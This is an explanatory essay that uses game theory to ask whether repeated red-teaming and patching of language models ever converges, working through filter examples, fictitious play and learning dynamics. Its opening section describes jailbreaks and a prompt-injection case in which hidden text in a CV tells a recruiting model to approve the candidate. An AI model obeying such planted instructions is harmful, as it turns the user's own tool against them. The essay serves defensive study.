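# Do Repeated Rounds of Red-Teaming and Patching Ever Converge?

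## The find-and-patch loop and what it would mean for it to converge

Companies that release large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, train them to refuse some requests, such as those for help with malware or a biological weapon. Many also add other safeguards, such as filters on what users send and what the model sends back. People find ways past these safeguards, the developer changes something to block them, and people find new ways, so the developer makes another change. Whether this cycle ever settles down is partly a question for experiments and partly one for game theory, which has long studied what happens when two opponents keep adjusting to each other. The answer also depends on what "converge" means. It can mean at least five different things here, and a developer can achieve one of them without getting any closer to another.

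### Attacks, red teams and patches

A jailbreak is an input that makes a model give help its safeguards are meant to prevent. The US standards agency NIST (2025) defines the term by the attacker's aim, which is to get around restrictions on the model's output. Some jailbreaks work for a single request, while a universal jailbreak works across many harmful requests, so an attacker who has one doesn't need to find a new jailbreak each time.

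In a prompt injection, the user is the victim rather than the attacker, as in a jailbreak. Many models now work as agents that read e-mail, browse the web or run programs on a user's behalf, and an attacker can hide instructions in what they read. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs. One candidate's CV contains hidden text telling the model to approve it for interview. If the model follows that instruction, the candidate has manipulated the recruiter's tool without ever having access to it.

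A red team attacks a system to find its flaws before somebody hostile does. Red teams began as groups of people, and many now include software. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that OpenAI trained to attack its other models. A patch is any change a developer makes in response to a discovered attack, such as retraining the model, adding a filter or writing a new rule.

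In each round of the loop, the red team tries inputs against the current system, with limited time, money or queries, until one works. The team records the attack, checks that it works more than once, and hands it to the developer. The developer patches the system, often by training the model on the attack and close variants until the model resists them. The red team then starts a new search, because the system has changed and the old attack mostly fails. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes such a loop running on a commercial browser agent.

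Outsiders also search for attacks, and they don't report the ones that work. An adaptive attacker designs or adjusts the attack to suit the current defence. Wen, He and colleagues (2026) complain in *MAGIC* that reactive patching tends to produce partial fixes, and that new exploits soon follow. The same sequence appears, much faster, in GPT-Red's training. The attacking model finds a strategy, the defending model learns to resist it, the attacker's success rate dips, and the attacker switches to another strategy.

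The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that succeed. It means little without a stated attacker and budget. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) noted that success rates for prompt injection had declined over time, but that sophisticated attackers still got past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. The result also depends on how successes are counted. In one of their measurements, Wallace and colleagues count the test cases in which at least one attack succeeds, rather than the share of attempts that succeed. If ten test cases get ten attempts each and exactly one attempt succeeds in every case, the success rate is 10% when counted by attempt and 100% when counted by test case.

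### The loop as a game

A game, in the mathematical sense, consists of players, their available strategies, and a payoff to each player for every combination of strategies. In the find-and-patch loop, the defender's strategies are the defences it could put in place, and the attacker's are the attacks it could send. If the attacker's payoff is the attack success rate and the defender's is the negative of that rate, the game is zero-sum, meaning that one side's gain is exactly the other's loss.

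Real developers and attackers do not quite play a zero-sum game. A developer that refused every request would stop every jailbreak but lose its customers. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) trains one model to play both sides, and addresses this problem by scoring a refusal of a harmless request as a win for the attacker. This keeps the game zero-sum, though few real jailbreakers would see such a refusal as a win. Attackers also use up time and other resources that the developer does not gain. The zero-sum version is still the sensible place to start, because it gives "equilibrium" a precise and fairly strong meaning.

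In an invented example, a developer has tuned one filter to stop attack A and another to stop attack B. The developer can run only one filter per request, because running both would block too many legitimate users. The entries are attack success rates.

| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| **Filter tuned to A** | 10% | 60% |
| **Filter tuned to B** | 50% | 20% |

A best response is the strategy that does best against what the other side is doing now. The attacker's best response to the A filter is attack B, which succeeds 60% of the time. The defender's best response to attack B is the B filter, which cuts the success rate to 20%. But the attacker's best response to the B filter is attack A, which succeeds 50% of the time, and the defender's best response to attack A is the A filter. In each of the four cells, one side can do better by switching, so none of them is stable.

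Rock-paper-scissors has the same difficulty. Nachbar (2023), in *Game Theory Basics I*, recalls an episode of *The Simpsons* in which Bart always plays rock and Lisa therefore plays paper. A player who chooses among the three at random, with equal chances, gives an opponent nothing to aim at. A choice made at random with fixed probabilities is a mixed strategy. In the filter example, the defender can draw a filter at random for each incoming request, taking the A filter with probability *p*. The two attacks then succeed at these rates:

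- attack A: 0.10*p* + 0.50(1 − *p*) = 0.50 − 0.40*p*
- attack B: 0.60*p* + 0.20(1 − *p*) = 0.20 + 0.40*p*

The attacker will send whichever attack has the higher success rate, so the defender wants to make that higher rate as low as possible. As *p* rises, the first attack's rate falls and the second's rises, so the defender does best where the two rates are equal. Setting 0.50 − 0.40*p* equal to 0.20 + 0.40*p* gives *p* = 0.375, where both attacks succeed 35% of the time.

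The attacker can do the same calculation. If it sends attack A with probability *q*, the A filter lets through 0.60 − 0.50*q* of its attempts and the B filter lets through 0.20 + 0.30*q*. These are equal at *q* = 0.5, where the success rate is again 35%. With the defender's probability at 0.375 and the attacker's at 0.5, neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone. Such a pair of strategies is called a Nash equilibrium, and the 35% success rate is the value of the game. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every finite two-player zero-sum game has such a value if the players can randomise.

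If the defender in this example had to commit to a single filter and the attacker knew which, the B filter would be the better choice, and 50% of attacks would get through. Randomising between the two filters lowers that to 35% without improving either one. The whole 15-point reduction depends on the attacker not knowing which filter its request will meet.

A defence's exploitability is how much more than the equilibrium value an attacker could gain by responding to it optimally. *Quantifying Feature Importance of Games and Strategies via Shapley Values* (2023) gives the formal definition for one player's strategy. A developer that always runs the A filter has an exploitability of 60 − 35 = 25 percentage points, and one that always runs the B filter has an exploitability of 15 points. If the developer tosses a fair coin to choose the filter, attack B succeeds 40% of the time, so the exploitability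 is 5 points. It reaches zero only when the developer runs the A filter with probability 0.375. Some papers apply the term to both players' strategies together. *Last-Iterate Convergence with Full and Noisy Feedback in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2022) defines exploitability as the sum of what each player could gain by switching strategies, which is zero exactly when the pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium.

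The best response is easy to find in a table with four cells, but nobody can list every possible input to a language model, so nobody can calculate the exploitability of a deployed one. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) addresses the same problem in large games such as chess and Go, where an exact best response is infeasible to compute, by holding one player fixed and training an opponent to beat it. Red-teaming a language model is much the same. The red team's success is a lower bound on what the best possible attacker could achieve, and the gap between the two is unknown.

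### Five meanings of "converge"

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes "break-fix cycles", repeated rounds of red-teaming and mitigation that continue until the system withstands a wide range of attacks. The description appears under a heading stating that the work of securing AI systems will never be complete. Both statements can be true, because the cycles can end in one sense and continue forever in another.

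In the plainest sense, the loop converges when the current defence stops changing. Game theorists have a stricter version, last-iterate convergence, in which the strategies actually in use approach an equilibrium. The stricter version is worth having, but a defence that has only stopped changing may be worth nothing. Suppose the developer in the example settles on the A filter and disbands its red team. Its defence has stopped changing, but an attacker who tries attack B still gets through 60% of the time. A long period without patches could mean that there are no attacks left for the red team to find, or that the team has run out of money to look for them.

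A defence can keep changing forever while its average settles. If the developer runs the A filter for three days, then the B filter for five, and repeats this indefinitely, the share of time spent on the A filter approaches 0.375, the defender's equilibrium probability. If the attacker's average also approaches its own equilibrium mixture, this is time-average convergence, meaning that the average of all strategies used so far approaches an equilibrium, whatever the current ones are doing. But attackers face the current filter, not the average, so anyone who worked out the schedule would send attack B for three days and attack A for the next five. To get the benefit of the average, the developer would have to pick a filter at random for every request, choosing the A filter with probability 0.375.

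Most people outside game theory probably take convergence to mean that no holes remain and every attack fails. The invented filter game rules this out, since 35% is the best that the defender can do. In some games, though, an equilibrium is perfectly safe. Liu and colleagues prove that if their attacker and defender reach a Nash equilibrium, the defender gives a safe response to any prompt. Wen and colleagues prove a similar theorem for a game played in sequence, where the defender sees the prompt before it answers. Both proofs assume that the defender always has a safe answer available, namely a refusal, and a defender that can pick out that answer for every prompt has no reason to accept anything worse. The filter game differs because none of the defender's options stops both attacks. We therefore can't infer how many attacks get through from the fact that a loop has reached equilibrium,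 unless we also know what the defender was able to choose from.

The theorems also assume that training reaches an equilibrium. Wen and colleagues call an exact equilibrium generally intractable for large language models and approximate it by training each side in turn. There are reasons to doubt that real systems reach it. NIST cites a theoretical result that if a model has any probability of showing an unwanted behaviour, some prompt exists that will trigger it. This is consistent with the safety theorems, which describe an endpoint where the unwanted behaviour is completely gone, but it means that some prompts can still trigger the behaviour in a system that has nearly reached that endpoint. For prompt injection, David C gives a more mechanical reason for doubt. Engineers fixed a similar weakness in databases by enforcing a separation between instructions and data. A language model has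 no such separation because it only predicts more text from the text it is given, and he thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fix prompt injection in the same way.

A more modest hope is that the attack success rate levels off above zero. This is easy to observe, but it doesn't show that the defence has settled. Suppose the attacker in the example keeps to its equilibrium mixture, half attack A and half attack B. Either filter then lets through 35% of attacks. The developer could keep switching filters arbitrarily, so that neither the current defence nor its average ever settled, and the measured success rate would still stay flat.

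Real measurements can also give conflicting evidence about whether the loop is levelling off. *CHASE* (2026) reports three cycles of training an attacker and a defender against each other. On five attacks held out of the training, the average StrongREJECT score, which rates how much real help a jailbroken answer gives, fell from 0.272 to 0.162 to 0.115. The paper calls the shrinking gains "the characteristic signature of a converging adversarial game". If the drops kept shrinking at the same ratio, the score would level off near 0.08, though three points are very little to extrapolate from. Over the same cycles, the success rate of the attacker in the loop rose from 0.51 to 0.62 to 0.76, although the bypasses it found became less useful, with their convincingness rating falling from 4.79 to 2.38 out of 5. "Converging" therefore describes the held-out scores much better than it describes the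 attacker's success rate.

The remaining sense of convergence concerns money and effort. An attack is worth making when the chance of success times the value of success exceeds the cost of trying. In an invented example, a success is worth 100 to the attacker and each attempt costs 40. At the equilibrium of the filter game, an attempt brings in 35 on average, so a sensible attacker wouldn't try, even though more than a third of attempts would work. If an attempt cost 1 instead, the attack would still pay even after the developer cut the success rate to 2%. A patch can change the cost of an attack without changing its success rate, or the reverse.

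Security engineers tend to aim at making attacks harder. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe the goal of operational security as making a successful attack cost more than the attacker stands to gain, ideally much more. After setting out the theoretical limits, NIST defends testing before release on similar grounds, because it can raise the difficulty of an attack beyond the effort or ability of would-be attackers. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of the UK AI Security Institute said that his team needed about 30 minutes to jailbreak some providers' latest models and about five hours for others. All of the models remained vulnerable, but the time needed to jailbreak them differed by a factor of ten. Davies attributed improvement in safeguards mainly to effort and investment, which suggests that developers have some control over it.

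Timbers and colleagues make the same distinction with chess. A strong program that loses to one very clever line of play and a program that always resigns are equally exploitable, since a perfect opponent beats both every time. The first is still the better player, and the difference can be measured by how much training an opponent needs before it learns to win. For this reason, *RvB* (2026), which sets an attacking and a defending AI system against each other over repeated rounds, measures separately how sophisticated an attack has to be to get through and how often the defence holds. The defence success rate reached 90% when the task was to harden software and 45% when it was to write safety rules against jailbreaks. The 45% figure alone doesn't show whether the attacks that got through took little effort.

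The absence of holes is the most demanding of the five meanings. It implies the cost condition, because an attacker cannot find an attack that does not exist, however much they spend. But a system can meet the cost condition and still have holes. The cost condition also has the drawback that it depends on who is attacking. Five hours of expert work may deter someone who wants to embarrass a company on social media, but probably not a group that wants help with a weapon. And once someone posts a universal jailbreak online, others can use it with almost no effort.

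## Why two sides that learn from each other can cycle

Suppose the developer in the two-filter example starts with the A filter, and each side always plays a best response to the other's current choice. The attack success rate then goes from 60% to 20%, 50%, 10% and back to 60%, falling each time the developer changes filters and rising each time the attacker changes attacks. After four moves, both sides are back where they started. Each patch cuts the success rate by 40 points, so a developer who only compared the rates before and after each patch would see only progress.

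The four rates average 35%, which equals the value of the game, but only the attacker's average play matches the equilibrium, with each attack used half the time. The developer has also used each filter half the time, but at equilibrium it would use the A filter 37.5% of the time. Attack B would therefore succeed 40% of the time against the developer's average mixture. The average rate matches the value partly by luck. If the B filter let through 40% of attack B rather than 20%, the same cycle would average 40%, while the value of the game would be about 43%.

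### Responding to the whole history

The cycling might happen because each side reacts only to the other's latest move. In 1949 George Brown suggested a different rule, which game theorists call fictitious play. Each side plays a best response to how often the other has made each move so far. A developer who retrains on every attack ever found, all weighted equally, is doing something close to this, while one who retrains only on the latest batch is closer to the four-step cycle.

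In the filter game, a developer following this rule uses the A filter when more than half of past attacks were attack A. The attacker sends attack B when the A filter was in place for more than 37.5% of past rounds. The table shows play that starts with the A filter and attack B. Both sides choose simultaneously, and each side keeps its current choice if its options are tied.

| Rounds | Filter in use | A filter's share of all rounds so far | Best attack against that average | Best attack against the filter in use |
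|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–7 | B | 14% | 44% | 50% |
| 8–15 | A | 60% | 44% | 60% |
| 16–37 | B | 24% | 40% | 50% |
| 38–55 | A | 49% | 40% | 60% |
| 56–93 | B | 29% | 38% | 50% |
| 94–121 | A | 45% | 38% | 60% |

The developer's average approaches 37.5%, and the success rate of the best attack against that average falls towards 35%. The filter in use never improves, but it changes less and less often, so it looks as if the defence is settling down. From round 56 to round 93 the developer makes no change, even though attack A gets through half the time in the last 20 of those rounds. The developer doesn't react because the long history of attack B still outweighs those 20 rounds.

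Robinson (1951), in *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game*, proved that the averages do this in every zero-sum game with finitely many strategies. Her proof compares the total that the best single attack would have earned against all the filters used so far with the total that the best single filter would have let through against all the attacks so far. She divides the history into long windows. If every strategy on both sides was a best response at some moment in a window, no strategy's total can have fallen far behind the others, so the gap between the two totals is at most a fixed multiple of the window's length. If some strategy was never a best response in the window, deleting it changes nothing. The window is then fictitious play in a smaller game, where the theorem already holds, so it adds very little to the gap. In either case the gap grows more slowly than the number of rounds,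 so the gap per round shrinks to zero.

Convergence can take a very long time. For a table with *m* rows and *n* columns, Robinson's argument gives a bound on the gap per round that shrinks like *t*^(−1/(*m*+*n*−2)) after *t* rounds. With ten strategies on each side, halving that bound takes about 262,000 times as many rounds. Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that the true rate was much faster, *t*^(−1/2), so that four times as many rounds would always halve the gap. The filter game roughly fits this, with a gap of 10 points after 15 rounds, 4.9 after 55 and 3.3 after 121.

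In other games the gap shrinks more slowly. *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (Wang, 2025) gives a game with ten strategies a side where the gap shrinks only like *t*^(−1/3). *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* (Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono, 2026) shows that the exponent can be arbitrarily close to zero. For every whole number *k* from 2 upwards, it constructs a game with (*k*+1)² − 5 strategies a side where the gap shrinks like *t*^(−1/*k*). When *k* is 8, the game has 76 strategies a side, and halving the gap takes 256 times as many rounds. These games are artificial, and mathematicians have no general account of which games converge quickly. But a language model has far more than 76 possible defences, and a developer who patches once a month completes only 120 rounds in ten years.

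Even the average need not settle on one point. *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point* (Moon, 2026) studies games where one player has a range of equally good equilibrium mixtures. One of Moon's examples can be restated with two filters, A and B, and three attacks. Each filter always blocks its own attack and never blocks the other filter's, while the third attack gets through 75% of the time whichever filter is on. If the defender uses filter A on between 25% and 75% of requests and filter B on the rest, no attack gets through more than 75% of the time. Moon proved that in games of this type, if the player's average starts outside the range, it approaches the range but never settles on a point in it, however the players break ties. This is harmless because every mixture in the range is equally good, but it means a defence can keep changing forever, even on average, after it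 has stopped getting better.

Robinson's theorem depends on the game being zero-sum. Lloyd Shapley's 1964 paper *Some Topics in Two-Person Games* shows this with a game in which each player picks a number from 1 to 3. The first player scores a point if the numbers match. The second scores a point by picking the number one below the first player's, with 3 counting as one below 1. Otherwise nobody scores, so the total is sometimes one point and sometimes zero. In the only equilibrium, both players choose at random, with an equal chance of picking each number. Fictitious play circles this equilibrium without ever closing in, even on average.

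Whether the average settles depends on how long each run of identical choices lasts. In rock-paper-scissors, which is zero-sum, Wang shows that the runs last 1, 3, 5, 7 rounds and so on. After *n* runs the players have played *n*² rounds, so the latest run makes up a share of the history that shrinks toward zero. In Shapley's game, each run eventually lasts about 1.47 times as long as the one before. The latest run therefore makes up about a third of the history, and each new run keeps shifting the average.

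Real developers and attackers do not play an exactly zero-sum game, so they cannot count on Robinson's result. An experiment with human players, *A Simple Test of Learning Theory*, is somewhat reassuring. It tested Shapley's discovery by having fixed pairs of people repeatedly play one of two three-strategy games. Theory predicted that learning would be stable in one game and unstable in the other. Average play was close to equilibrium in both, although the data showed strong cycles.

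### Why low regret is a promise about averages

Another weakness of fictitious play is that it is predictable. If the attacker knows the developer is following it, the attacker can work out which filter is coming and send the attack that beats it, succeeding 60% of the time against the A filter and 50% against the B filter. The developer ends up alternating evenly between the two, so the average success rate is 55%. Keeping either filter in place permanently would have let through only 35% of the same attacks, half of which were A and half B.

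The 20-point difference is the developer's average regret, meaning how much worse it did than the best fixed strategy in hindsight. A no-regret learning rule drives average regret to zero whatever the opponent does, usually by changing the player's strategy more gradually. *Fast and Furious Symmetric Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (Lazarsfeld, Piliouras and colleagues, 2025) describes fictitious play as the version of such rules without this gradual adjustment. In multiplicative weights, a common no-regret rule, the player keeps a weight for every strategy, multiplies the weights of strategies that would have done well in the last round by a larger factor than the others, and then picks a strategy at random in proportion to the weights. With suitably small adjustments, average regret shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the number of rounds.

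When both sides of a zero-sum game have low regret, their average strategies must be close to equilibrium. To prove this for the filter game, let *s* be the average success rate over the whole history, and suppose that each side's average regret is at most 1 point.

- The developer did nearly as well as the best fixed filter, so the best filter against the attacker's average mixture lets through at least *s* − 1.
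- The attacker did nearly as well as the best fixed attack, so the best attack against the developer's average mixture succeeds at most *s* + 1.
- Against any attack mixture, some filter lets through no more than the value of the game, 35%. By the first point, *s* is therefore at most 36%.
- The best attack against the developer's average therefore succeeds at most 37% of the time, within 2 points of the value.

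This argument does not depend on the order of the rounds. If you shuffled the rounds in the complete record of a contest, both sides' regret and averages would stay the same. A contest in which both sides move steadily towards equilibrium can therefore have the same regret as one in which they cycle, so a developer cannot tell from low regret which is happening.

### Why play returns to where it began

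Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017), in *Cycles in Adversarial Regularized Learning*, worked out what happens round by round. They studied a large family of no-regret rules called "follow the regularized leader". Each player keeps a running score *y* for every strategy, equal to the total payoff that strategy would have earned so far. The player then chooses the mixed strategy *x* that maximises

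⟨*y*, *x*⟩ − *h*(*x*)

where ⟨*y*, *x*⟩ is the average score under the mixture *x*, and *h* is a penalty that is usually smallest for an even mixture. Without the penalty, the player would put everything on the leading strategy, as in fictitious play. One choice of penalty produces multiplicative weights and another produces a form of gradient descent. To keep the mathematics clean, the paper lets both players adjust continuously rather than in steps. This is about as favourable as conditions get, since average regret then shrinks like 1/*t*.

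Their main theorem concerns games with an equilibrium in which both players use all their strategies, as in the filter game. From almost every starting point, play returns arbitrarily close to where it began infinitely many times, so it cannot converge to anywhere else. Mathematicians call this repeated return Poincaré recurrence, after Henri Poincaré, who proved the underlying theorem in 1890.

The proof has two parts. The first is a quantity that never changes during play, much like the energy of a frictionless pendulum. In general it is the sum, over the two players, of *h*\*(*y*) − ⟨*y*, *x*\*⟩, where *x*\* is the player's equilibrium mixture and *h*\*(*y*) is the largest value that ⟨*y*, *x*⟩ − *h*(*x*) can take. For the filter game under multiplicative weights, with the A filter on a share *p* of requests and attack A making up a share *q* of attacks, it works out as

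−0.375 ln *p* − 0.625 ln(1 − *p*) − 0.5 ln *q* − 0.5 ln(1 − *q*).

The developer's half of this expression changes at a rate equal to the developer's current advantage over its equilibrium mixture, and the attacker's half changes in the same way. The developer's equilibrium mixture lets through 35% of attacks whatever the attacker sends, and the attacker's equilibrium mixture succeeds 35% of the time against any filter. If the current success rate is *s* percent, the developer's advantage is 35 − *s* and the attacker's is *s* − 35. These sum to zero, so the total stays constant.

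The quantity is smallest at the equilibrium, so play that starts anywhere else never reaches it. The quantity also rises without limit as any share approaches zero, so neither side completely abandons a strategy. Suppose the developer starts with the A filter on 80% of requests, and the attacker splits evenly between its strategies. The developer's share then swings between 80% and about 6% for as long as the game lasts. The best attack succeeds 52% of the time at one extreme and about 48% at the other.

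Play that stays on a fixed track could still converge to a point on it, and the second part of the proof rules this out. A small cloud of slightly different starting positions, described by the differences between each player's scores, moves and stretches as play proceeds, but its volume stays the same. This is because the payoff to each of a player's strategies depends only on what the opponent is doing, not on the player's own mixture. If play were converging, the cloud would shrink towards a point.

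Recurrence then follows from a packing argument. The constant quantity confines the cloud to a bounded region, which cannot hold infinitely many separate clouds of equal volume, so the cloud must eventually overlap a position it occupied earlier. Tracing both positions back in time by the same amount shows that the cloud must also overlap its starting position. The argument works however small the cloud is.

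Mertikopoulos and colleagues found the same cycling when the two players use different penalties, and in networks where many players compete in pairs. The players settle only when the game has a unique equilibrium in pure strategies, meaning that each side has a single best choice and no need to randomise. In games between these extremes, the players stop using strategies that appear in no equilibrium and cycle among the rest. A loop of red-teaming and patching can therefore eliminate bad defences and still cycle among the better ones.

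A new filter could give the developer such a game. If it let through 5% of attack A and 8% of attack B, the developer would always prefer it, the attacker would always send attack B, and both sides would settle. If it let through 5% of each, the attacker would have no reason to prefer either attack and might never settle, but the same theorem implies that the developer would still converge to the new filter. The developer therefore needs one defence that is the right choice in every equilibrium, such as the safe refusal that is always available in the game of Liu and colleagues.

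### Steps of a realistic size

Patches arrive one at a time, and discrete steps make matters worse. Bailey and Piliouras (2018), in *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games*, proved that under step-by-step multiplicative weights, play moves away from a fully mixed equilibrium and towards the boundary, where players almost never use some of their strategies. This happens even if the steps shrink over time or the two players use different learning rules. *Chaos, Extremism and Optimism* (2020) extends the result to show that in almost all zero-sum games play does not stay within any reasonable range of the equilibrium, although its theorem does not cover ordinary rock-paper-scissors. According to *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (2021), actual play concentrates around deterministic choices. Two learners that randomise can therefore end up acting much like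 the pair in the four-step cycle, each choosing one option almost every time until the other side's response makes it a bad choice.

In a simpler game, the attacker controls a number *x* and wants the product *xy* to be large, while the developer controls *y* and wants it to be small. The equilibrium is at *x* = 0 and *y* = 0, where neither can gain by moving alone. Each side takes gradient steps of size 0.1, so the attacker adds 0.1*y* to *x* and the developer subtracts 0.1*x* from *y*.

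If both move at once, each step multiplies the squared distance from equilibrium by exactly 1.01, because

(*x* + 0.1*y*)² + (*y* − 0.1*x*)² = 1.01(*x*² + *y*²).

After 100 steps the distance from the equilibrium has grown by a factor of 1.01⁵⁰, or about 1.64, and after 1,000 steps by a factor of about 145. Continuous play would follow a circle around the equilibrium, but each step follows the tangent and so lands slightly outside the circle. Smaller steps slow the drift without stopping it. With steps of 0.01, it takes 1,000 steps instead of 100 to move as far around the equilibrium, and the distance grows by about 5%.

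If the sides take turns, the developer sees the attacker's new *x* before changing *y*. In *Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent*, Bailey, Gidel and Piliouras (2019) proved that a slightly altered energy, here *x*² + *y*² + 0.1*xy*, then stays constant, so play cycles instead of diverging. From a start at *x* = 1, *y* = 0, the distance from equilibrium stays between about 0.98 and 1.03 forever, and play comes back close to its start roughly every 63 steps. Their theorem covers any game of this type, as long as the steps are not too large, and also shows that play stays a minimum distance from equilibrium.

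A red team and a patch team inside one company take turns, as do the attacker and defender that Wen and colleagues train. In the self-play of Liu and colleagues, one model plays both sides, so an update can change attacker and defender together, which is closer to simultaneous play. Outside attackers are harder to classify. If a patch takes a month to prepare and attackers change methods in the meantime, the patch responds to their old methods, and this same lag makes simultaneous steps spiral outwards.

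Step size matters at least as much. *Optimism Without Regularization* (Lazarsfeld, Piliouras and colleagues, 2025) compares learning rules in games with two strategies a side. Taking turns substantially improves the guarantee on regret when the steps are small. But in fictitious play, where each side jumps straight to its best response, total regret still grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of rounds, about the same as without turns. Robinson noticed in 1951 that taking turns seemed faster in numerical examples, which is compatible with this result because the speedup could be a constant factor. A developer who trains a model on a new attack until the attack stops working is taking something much closer to a jump than to a step of 0.1, so the two-filter cycle is probably the better picture of this loop. In that cycle, the sides take turns and each overreacts, and the swings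 stay bounded only because there are just two filters.

### What a developer gives up by shipping only the latest model

Most of the encouraging results so far concern averages over many rounds, but an attacker faces only the filter currently in place. By round 121 of the fictitious play above, the mix of filters the developer has used is a fairly good defence, since the best attack against it succeeds 38% of the time. But the filter in place in that round is the A filter, and attack B beats it 60% of the time. A developer who ships only the latest version therefore has a defence no better after 121 rounds than it had in the first.

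To get the 38%, the developer would have to keep its old versions and choose among them at random for each request, in proportion to how many rounds each had been in use. This mix would include bad early versions, because the guarantee covers the plain average of everything the developer has deployed. Those versions become harmless only as later rounds outnumber them.

This is easy with two filters but expensive with large models. Keeping every past model available multiplies the cost of serving users, and there is no simple way to merge the models into one, because averaging the parameters of two neural networks doesn't generally produce a network whose behaviour is the average of theirs. Perolat, Munos and colleagues (2020), in *From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games*, describe such networks as "inherently difficult to time-average". One workaround, neural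 fictitious self-play, trains a separate network to imitate the learner's past behaviour, but Perolat and colleagues point out that it needed two stores of data, 600 and 2,000 times the size of the game. Such difficulties are a good part of why researchers have looked for learning rules that remove the cycle itself.

Many developers would find it easier to keep old attacks than old defences. Training each new version against the whole archive of attacks, instead of best-responding to the latest ones, is something like fictitious play, in which the long-run average converges to equilibrium if the game is zero-sum. The version in use at any given time may still not converge, and as the archive grows, the developer reacts more slowly to a change of tactics. Weighting recent attacks more heavily speeds up the reaction but moves the process back towards the four-step cycle.

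Mixing in old defences helps only if they still stop something that the new one lets through. If each version is at least as good as the last against every attack, shipping the latest version is better than mixing. A developer can get some idea of which case applies by running archived attacks against the current model. In the filter game, attack A succeeds 10% of the time against the A filter, but its success rate returns to 50% when the developer switches to the B filter to stop attack B.

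## Which learning rules settle, and what no rule can guarantee

Two sides that learn from each other can settle instead of cycling. In the *xy* game, where the attacker chooses *x* and the developer chooses *y*, ordinary gradient steps spiral outwards or circle, but a small change to the steps makes both sides settle at the equilibrium. Researchers now have rules that settle in every two-player zero-sum game with a finite table of payoffs, and have proved how fast some of them settle. But the proofs assume that both players follow the rule, and outside attackers have no reason to. In games that are not zero-sum, nobody has found a practical rule that always settles, and there may not be one.

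### Looking one step ahead

Ordinary gradient steps overshoot because each side responds to the other's current position, which has changed by the time the response takes effect. In the extragradient method, which Galina Korpelevich published in 1976, each side responds to where the other is heading. Both sides take a trial step and compute their gradients at the point they reach, then return to where they started and take the real step using those gradients.

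In red-teaming, the developer would draft a patch against the current attacks while the red team drafted new attacks against the current system. The developer would then set its draft aside and patch the original system against the new attacks. The red team would return to its earlier attacks and adapt them to the draft patch.

With steps of 0.1 in the *xy* game, the trial steps lead to *x* + 0.1*y* and *y* − 0.1*x*. The real steps are then:

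- new *x* = *x* + 0.1(*y* − 0.1*x*) = 0.99*x* + 0.1*y*
- new *y* = *y* − 0.1(*x* + 0.1*y*) = 0.99*y* − 0.1*x*

Squaring and adding these shows that each step multiplies the squared distance from equilibrium by 0.99² + 0.1² = 0.9901. After 100 steps the distance is 0.9901⁵⁰, or about 0.61, of its starting value, and after 1,000 steps it is below 1%. Ordinary simultaneous steps increase the distance by a factor of 1.64 in 100 steps.

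*A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks* (Gidel, Berard and colleagues, 2018) gives the multiplier for a general step size η as 1 − η² + η⁴. The distance therefore shrinks for any step below 1, fastest at about 0.7. It stays constant at a step of exactly 1 and grows at larger steps. Looking ahead does not make the process converge when the steps are too large, such as retraining a model until a new attack stops working.

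Extragradient needs two gradient calculations for every step. The optimistic gradient method needs one, because each side uses its previous gradient to guess the next. It steps along twice the current gradient minus the previous one, so a player whose gradient has risen from 0.5 to 0.6 acts as if it were 0.7. People training generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network produces images and another tries to tell them from real ones, revived interest in the method. *Training GANs with Optimism* (2017) showed that in games like *xy* the players' latest strategies, not only their averages, end up close to equilibrium. De Montbrun and Renault (2022), in *Optimistic Gradient Descent Ascent in Zero-Sum and General-Sum Bilinear Games*, calculated exactly how fast they approach it. With steps of 0.1 in the *xy* game, the distance to equilibrium again falls to about 0.61 of its starting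 value in 100 steps. The method can fail once the step exceeds 1/√3, or about 0.58.

The two sides can use different step sizes. Korpelevich's original proof for such games assumed equal steps, but *Convergence of Gradient Methods on Bilinear Zero-Sum Games* (2019) analyses versions with a separate step for each player. In the *xy* game, the rate of settling depends only on the product of the two steps, because stretching one axis and squeezing the other turns unequal steps into equal ones. An attacker with steps of 0.4 and a developer with steps of 0.025 settle at the same rate as two players with steps of 0.1.

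### Pulling towards a reference strategy

Penalising each side for moving away from a reference strategy, a form of regularization, can also stop the spiral. Suppose the reference in the *xy* game is *x* = 1 and *y* = 0, the attacker's penalty is 0.1(*x* − 1)², and the developer's is 0.1*y*². Ordinary simultaneous steps of 0.1 now converge, because the penalties pull play inwards more than the steps push it outwards.

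But play converges to the equilibrium of the game with penalties, at about *x* = 0.04 and *y* = −0.19, rather than to that of the original game. A weaker penalty brings this point closer to the original equilibrium, but a penalty below about a quarter of the strength used here no longer stops the spiral.

Perolat and colleagues got round this by moving the reference. Once play settles, its resting point becomes the new reference, and the process starts again. In the *xy* game, each repetition cuts the distance from the true equilibrium to about a fifth, so three repetitions bring it below 1%. Companies already use a similar penalty when training language models, to keep a new model close to an earlier version. Cai, Luo and colleagues (2025) point out in *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* that players have to tune a fixed penalty to the number of rounds they plan to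 play, and that the guarantee covers only the last of those rounds.

### How fast the strategies in use can settle

Cai and colleagues found a more direct method. Each side privately runs an ordinary no-regret rule, but plays the average of all the strategies that rule has produced so far. If those averages converge, the strategies actually played converge too.

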